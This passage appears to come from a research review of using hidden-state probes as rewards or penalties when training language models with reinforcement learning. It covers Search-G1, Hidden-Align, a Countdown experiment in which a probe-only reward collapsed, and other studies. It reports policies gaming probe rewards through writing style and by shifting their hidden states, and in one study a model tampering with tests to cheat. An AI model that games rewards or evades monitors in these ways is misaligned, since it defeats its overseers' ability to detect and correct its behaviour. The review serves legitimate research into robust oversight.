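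They then trained the generator inside this loop with the verifier frozen, starting from a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy on its first attempts, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier group and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder one. Further ordinary training gave no improvement. Most of the gain didn't require the trained verifier. Across both groups, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with it and to 29.8% when the generator gave itself feedback. The trained verifier made a larger difference after 20 rounds, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

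This design prevents the generator from exploiting the verifier's errors because the verifier never sets the reward. The generator is rewarded only if its final answer matches the answer key, so it gains nothing when the verifier accepts a wrong answer. However, the method needs reference solutions to train the verifier and an answer key to train the generator. The experiments also don't show whether the trained verifier would remain reliable if it were used as the reward.

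## Can a hidden-state score safely be used as a reward?

The verifiers in those experiments read text, so a policy could fool them only by writing something different. If a probe reads the policy's own hidden states, training can also change a response's score without changing its text, because every update alters the weights that produce those states.

For example, the earlier toy probe has weights of (1, 1, 2). If a wrong answer has the hidden state (0, −1, −0.5), the weighted total is −2 and the score is 0.12. If training then adds 1 to each number in the hidden state, the same text has the hidden state (1, 0, 0.5), a total of 2 and a score of 0.88.

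Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, call this representation evasion. They contrast it with semantic evasion, in which the policy writes text that the probe would have misjudged even before training. To tell the two apart, they run the same response through the trained model and the original one and compare the probe's scores. If the scores differ, training has changed the hidden states.

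### Ways to connect a probe to training

The probe can read the policy's own hidden states, those of a frozen copy of the model that processes the policy's text, or those of a different model. With a frozen copy, shifts in the policy's hidden states can't affect the score, so only semantic evasion remains. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed probe on a separate, frozen judge model to supply the reward. The probe's labels cost about $2.43.

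The probe can stay fixed or be refitted as the policy changes. Refitting keeps it accurate on the policy's current responses, but also keeps changing the reward.

Finally, the score can be used as a reward or as part of the loss. As a reward, it affects the update for response $y_i$, which follows $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$, only through the advantage $A_i$, a single number that contains no information about why the score was high. If the score is part of the loss, the update follows $\nabla_\theta\, p(h_\theta)$, the gradient of the probe's output $p$ with respect to the weights that produced the hidden state $h_\theta$. This update pushes the hidden state roughly in the direction that raises the score fastest, which is (1, 1, 2) for the toy probe.

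An ordinary reward is enough to cause representation evasion, even though passing gradients through the probe looks more dangerous. Wong and colleagues observed evasion in all their runs that used a probe's output only as a penalty.

### Search-G1: probes that rank right answers

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, trained models that can look up documents before answering a question. A correctness reward treats all right answers alike, even if the model searched needlessly or ignored what it found. Search-G1 uses two probes to distinguish these cases:

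1. Freeze a copy of the current policy, called the snapshot.
2. Have the snapshot answer 300 questions without searching. Train one probe on the hidden state at the end of the normal prompt to predict whether the snapshot gets the answer right this way. Its output is $b$.
3. Let the snapshot search and answer. Then delete the retrieved documents, keep the reasoning, and have it answer again. Train another probe on the hidden state at the end of the original answer to predict whether the answer changes. Its output is $d$.
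4. Use both probes in the reward for about 25 updates. Each new response goes through the snapshot, which supplies the hidden states.
5. Take a new snapshot, generate new labels and refit both probes.

The reward depends first on whether the answer is right:

| Response | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Unreadable | −0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.05 |
| Right, without searching | $1 + 0.5b$ |
| Right, after searching | $1 + 0.6\,d(1-b)$, minus 0.02 for more than one search |

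Suppose $d$ is 0.9. If the model probably doesn't know the answer ($b = 0.2$), a right answer earns a reward of 1.43 after one search and 1.10 without searching. If it probably does know ($b = 0.9$), a right answer earns 1.05 after one search and 1.45 without searching.

A wrong answer always gets a reward of 0.05 and a right one at least 0.98, so the probes only affect how right answers rank against each other. When every answer in a group is right, all differences in reward come from the probes, and GRPO magnifies even small ones.

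On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with Search-G1 reached 45.3% accuracy with 2.1 searches per question. Training with a correctness reward and a fixed bonus for answering directly gave 35.2% accuracy with 3.3 searches. Search-G1 was 1.6 points more accurate than the best of the ten comparison methods, but with four runs per method, that difference is too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

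Human annotators found that the retrieved documents fully supported 73% of Search-G1's correct answers, compared with 47% for the correctness reward and 68% for a reward based on GPT-5's judgement. When wrong answers were also counted, on a shared set of 600 questions, Search-G1 and the GPT-5 reward were about equal. Search-G1 therefore seems to match the GPT-5 reward without the expense of calling a judge during training.

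Cheng and colleagues also varied how often they refitted the probes. These results are for 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The evidence score runs from 0.3 to 1 and is higher when answers change after someone alters the relevant fact in the documents. (Right answers given without searching count as 1.)

| Probes refitted | Accuracy, 3B model | Evidence score, 3B | Searches per question, 3B | Accuracy, 7B model |
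| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 35.7% | 0.91 | 3.2 | 46.6% |
| Every 50 updates | 36.0% | 0.94 | 2.7 | 46.8% |
| Every 25 updates | 36.8% | 0.97 | 2.8 | 47.5% |
| Every 10 updates | 33.3% | 0.90 | 3.6 | 44.5% |

Without refitting, the probes became almost useless. By update 150, their AUROC on the 3-billion-parameter model had fallen to 0.59 for predicting whether the answer depends on the documents, and to 0.48 for predicting whether the model could answer without them. Refitted probes scored 0.88 and 0.79. Yet accuracy was only about a point lower with the probes that weren't refitted, probably because the answer key still separated right answers from wrong ones and the outdated probes mostly added noise to the ranking of right answers.

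Refitting every 10 updates was worse than never refitting, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain why. Errors in each new fit may be part of the problem, since reducing the calibration set from 300 questions to 100 lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Frequent refitting may change the reward before the policy can adapt to it.

### Hidden-Align: making right responses more alike

Hidden-Align passes gradients through the policy's own hidden states, and has no probe. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, noticed that right responses to the same maths problem have similar hidden states just before the model writes its final answer in a box. The average cosine similarity there was about 0.84. They added a term to the loss that pulls these hidden states closer together:

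$$L = L_{\text{DAPO}} + \lambda\left(1 - \text{average similarity of right responses}\right)$$

$L_{\text{DAPO}}$ is the loss of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The extra term applies only when a group contains at least two correct responses. Average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks rose from 37.4% with DAPO alone to 41.2% with the extra term for the 1.7B Qwen3 model, from 52.0% to 58.2% for the 4B model, and from 60.3% to 65.7% for the 14B model.

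Applying the extra loss only to correct responses limits the risk, because a wrong answer can't lower that loss however similar its hidden state is to the others. In the earlier example of the discounted coat, sixteen responses that all say £48 would be very similar, but none would enter the calculation. Without this restriction, the loss would reinforce whatever mistake the responses share.

Wang and colleagues tested a version that pulls all responses together, right or wrong. On four of the benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6% with this version, compared with 49.7% for Hidden-Align and 41.7% for DAPO alone. Restricting the pull to correct responses therefore accounts for most of the gain. Training didn't collapse without the restriction, perhaps because the weight on the extra loss was small. At ten times that weight, training diverged even with the restriction.

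It is less clear why Hidden-Align works. Wang and colleagues argue that it helps the model form a shared "correct decision" representation. But they use the last layer's hidden state, which the model uses only to predict the next token, and here that token starts the answer box. These states could become more alike without encoding whether the answer is right. A version that pushed all responses apart also beat DAPO on all four benchmarks, averaging 45.3%, so some of the gain may come from a general effect of the extra loss or from noise between runs. The results have no error bars.

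### The Countdown experiment: an accurate probe as the whole reward

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested replacing the answer check entirely with a probe. This is a student report from a Stanford course, and its reward experiments used only Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They confirmed the probe's accuracy and its value for choosing answers on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but didn't train that model on the probe's score.

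They first trained the small model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, with an exact checker as the reward. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the reasoning to predict whether the next answer would be right. On new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98 overall and averaged 0.93 within individual problems, so it wasn't just separating easy problems from hard ones. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

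Next, they used the probe's score as the only reward for 100 steps. The probe stayed fixed, but it read a copy of the policy that they replaced with the latest version each round, so it followed any changes in the hidden states. One run started from the model that had trained with the exact checker, and the other from the model before that training:

| Starting model | Average probe score | Accuracy of first answer |
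| --- | --- | --- |
| After training with the checker | 0.45 → 0.99 | 55.0% → 23.6% |
| Before training with the checker | 0.47 → 0.99 | 29.0% → 7.3% |

In the run that started after checker training, the probe score and accuracy moved together for about 30 steps and then diverged. In the other run they diverged almost immediately, probably because the probe had been trained on a different model's responses.

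Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute this to the probe having partly learned a style, because right answers in its training data more often came with phrases such as "step by step" and "therefore". To test this, they counted how many of seven such features each response contained. After checker training, 15% of responses had at least three, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the probe-reward run that started from the earlier model, every response had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the policy from that run answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

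This is semantic evasion, and a text classifier could have failed in the same way. The hidden states may have shifted too, but Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't score the new responses with the original model, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

They also report that the probe's direction gained influence over the model's answers. After probe training, pushing hidden states along it gave 8 points higher accuracy than pushing them in a random direction, a gap that hadn't existed before. This evidence is weak because the test used only 97 partial responses and most of the gap came from the random push lowering accuracy. Pushing along the probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points compared with no push.

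Multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's score prevented the collapse. The checker gives 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a readable wrong one and 0 for an unreadable one, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1. On 500 new problems, first-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone, but the difference wasn't significant in an analysis of one response per problem. Training was also stable, with 59.8% accuracy, when the probe was used only to pick which four of eight responses to learn from and the checker still set the reward.

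Like Huang and colleagues' small bonus for wrong answers, that cap might not help under GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong. If four wrong answers have probe scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, GRPO would give the first an advantage of 1.73. RLOO, the algorithm Yeung and Ramaswamy used, would give it only 0.08 because it subtracts the average reward of the other responses without dividing by the standard deviation. Search-G1 avoids this problem by giving every readable wrong answer the same reward.

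### Probes as penalties for cheating

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem. A probe on the model's hidden states flagged suspected cheating, and each flag reduced the response's reward. They ran every setting ten times.

In most runs, the model still learned to cheat, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one. Simulated detectors with random errors did as well as the probe or better at similar or lower accuracy, so the probe's initial accuracy doesn't explain this. Random errors left no pattern to exploit, and with a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time, the average reward was about 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

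The policy first found cheating responses that the probe already missed. Its hidden states shifted later, once cheating was common. Dropping flagged responses from the update, rather than penalising them, prevented the shift but not the cheating. So preventing the policy from evading the probe by changing its hidden states isn't enough if the probe already misses some kinds of cheating in the text it judges.

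A probe trained on examples of cheating from three earlier runs worked much better. It prevented cheating completely when Wong and colleagues repeated those runs, and the hidden states didn't shift. It also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but the hidden states in those runs shifted about as much as with the original probe. A low rate of cheating therefore doesn't show that the probe still works.

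Results on other tasks were mixed. On medical questions, the loophole was agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. When Wong and colleagues made the probe more sensitive, used easier questions and dropped flagged responses, the rate of wrong agreement was 22 points lower than without a probe and matched that of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by only 1.2 points. A probe against invented facts in biographies brought an improvement of only 9 points. It caught 68% of the bad examples in its training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the policy learned to exploit the reward.

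### Stable training without an answer key

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes as a reward without an answer key and without a collapse. The team trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct false claims in its own writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labelled example corrections, and the probes were trained to predict those labels. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by scores for whether the correction was readable and on topic. While Gemma was being trained, the probes took their input from a frozen copy of the original model.

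The paper reports 58% fewer false claims, but that figure includes the effect of running the probes while the model writes and choosing the best of 32 corrections. Without these steps, the trained policy made 10% fewer false claims than the original model. It made about the same number of claims overall (63.4 per response, compared with 63.6), so the reduction didn't come just from making fewer claims. The probes also remained useful after training, choosing corrections equally well using the trained policy's hidden states or the original model's.

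Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy and the text checks for preventing evasion. That is plausible, but they didn't try training without those safeguards. They also say that longer training could change the result.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares two ways of using a probe for toxic language to fine-tune Gemma-3-1B. In one, the probe ranked several responses to each prompt, and the model learned to prefer the least toxic response over the most toxic. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, or to 11% when a text classifier did the ranking instead. After training, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.98. However, the probe ranked only responses the original model had written before training, so the model had no chance to learn by trial and error what would fool the probe.

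In the other, Wehner and Fritz trained the model on toxic comments and passed gradients through a frozen probe to limit how toxic it became. Toxic responses rose from 22% to 35% with the probe and to 38% without it. The probe's AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96 after training with it, compared with 0.97 after training without it. The experiment was run once with 100 test prompts, so the three-point difference in toxicity is three responses.

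### Is it safer to freeze a probe or refit it?

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum discussion, includes an argument against regularly refitting the probe. A policy trained against a frozen probe only has to avoid that one probe, so a new probe can probably find the same information afterwards. Refitting the probe during training may instead leave the policy with hidden states that no simple probe can read.

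Wehner and Fritz's results offer some support for the claim about frozen probes. After they passed gradients through a frozen probe, newly trained probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97. Search-G1 provides some evidence against the worry about refitting, since its refitted probes were still accurate after 150 updates. But hiding information from the probes would have added little to the policy's reward, because the answer key already determined most of it. A stronger test would refit a probe that penalises behaviour the rest of the reward encourages.

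### What separates the stable cases from the collapses

| Experiment | Hidden states | Probe | Role in training | Other check on the response | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-G1 | Recent snapshot | Refitted | Bonus for right answers | Answer key | Stable |
| Hidden-Align | Policy's own | None | Gradient, right answers only | Answer key | Stable at a small weight |
| Countdown, probe alone | Latest policy | Fixed | Whole reward | None | Collapse |
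| Countdown, probe × checker | Latest policy | Fixed | Multiplies the reward | Exact checker | Stable |
| Programming with a loophole | Policy's own | Fixed | Penalty | Tests the policy can tamper with | Mostly failed |
| Correcting false claims | Original model | Fixed | Main part of the reward | Readability and relevance | Stable |
| Toxicity, ranked responses | Original model | Fixed | Chooses examples once | None | Stable |
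| Toxicity, gradient | Policy's own | Fixed | Part of the loss | None | Stable, little effect |

The Countdown experiment offers the clearest comparison. The same kind of probe caused a collapse when used alone, but not when an exact checker limited the reward for wrong answers. Search-G1 and Hidden-Align have similar protection. The programming experiment shows that the check used alongside the probe has to be reliable, because its tests had the loophole that the probe was supposed to guard against.

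An answer key doesn't seem necessary, since Prasad and colleagues trained without one. Their probe read a frozen model, which probably helped but can't fully explain their success, because the Countdown policy fooled its probe through writing style, which a frozen model would also have processed. The task may have mattered more, because Prasad and colleagues' policy had to retract or correct one specific claim, which leaves less room for empty but high-scoring text than a free-form solution does.

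These comparisons differ in task, model and length of training, so they can't isolate the effect of any one design choice. None of the probes measured whether the reasoning supports the answer, and a probe that did might be easier or harder to exploit than a correctness probe. Testing this would require training on the same task with and without an answer key, with the probe reading the policy's own hidden states in some runs and those of a frozen copy in others.
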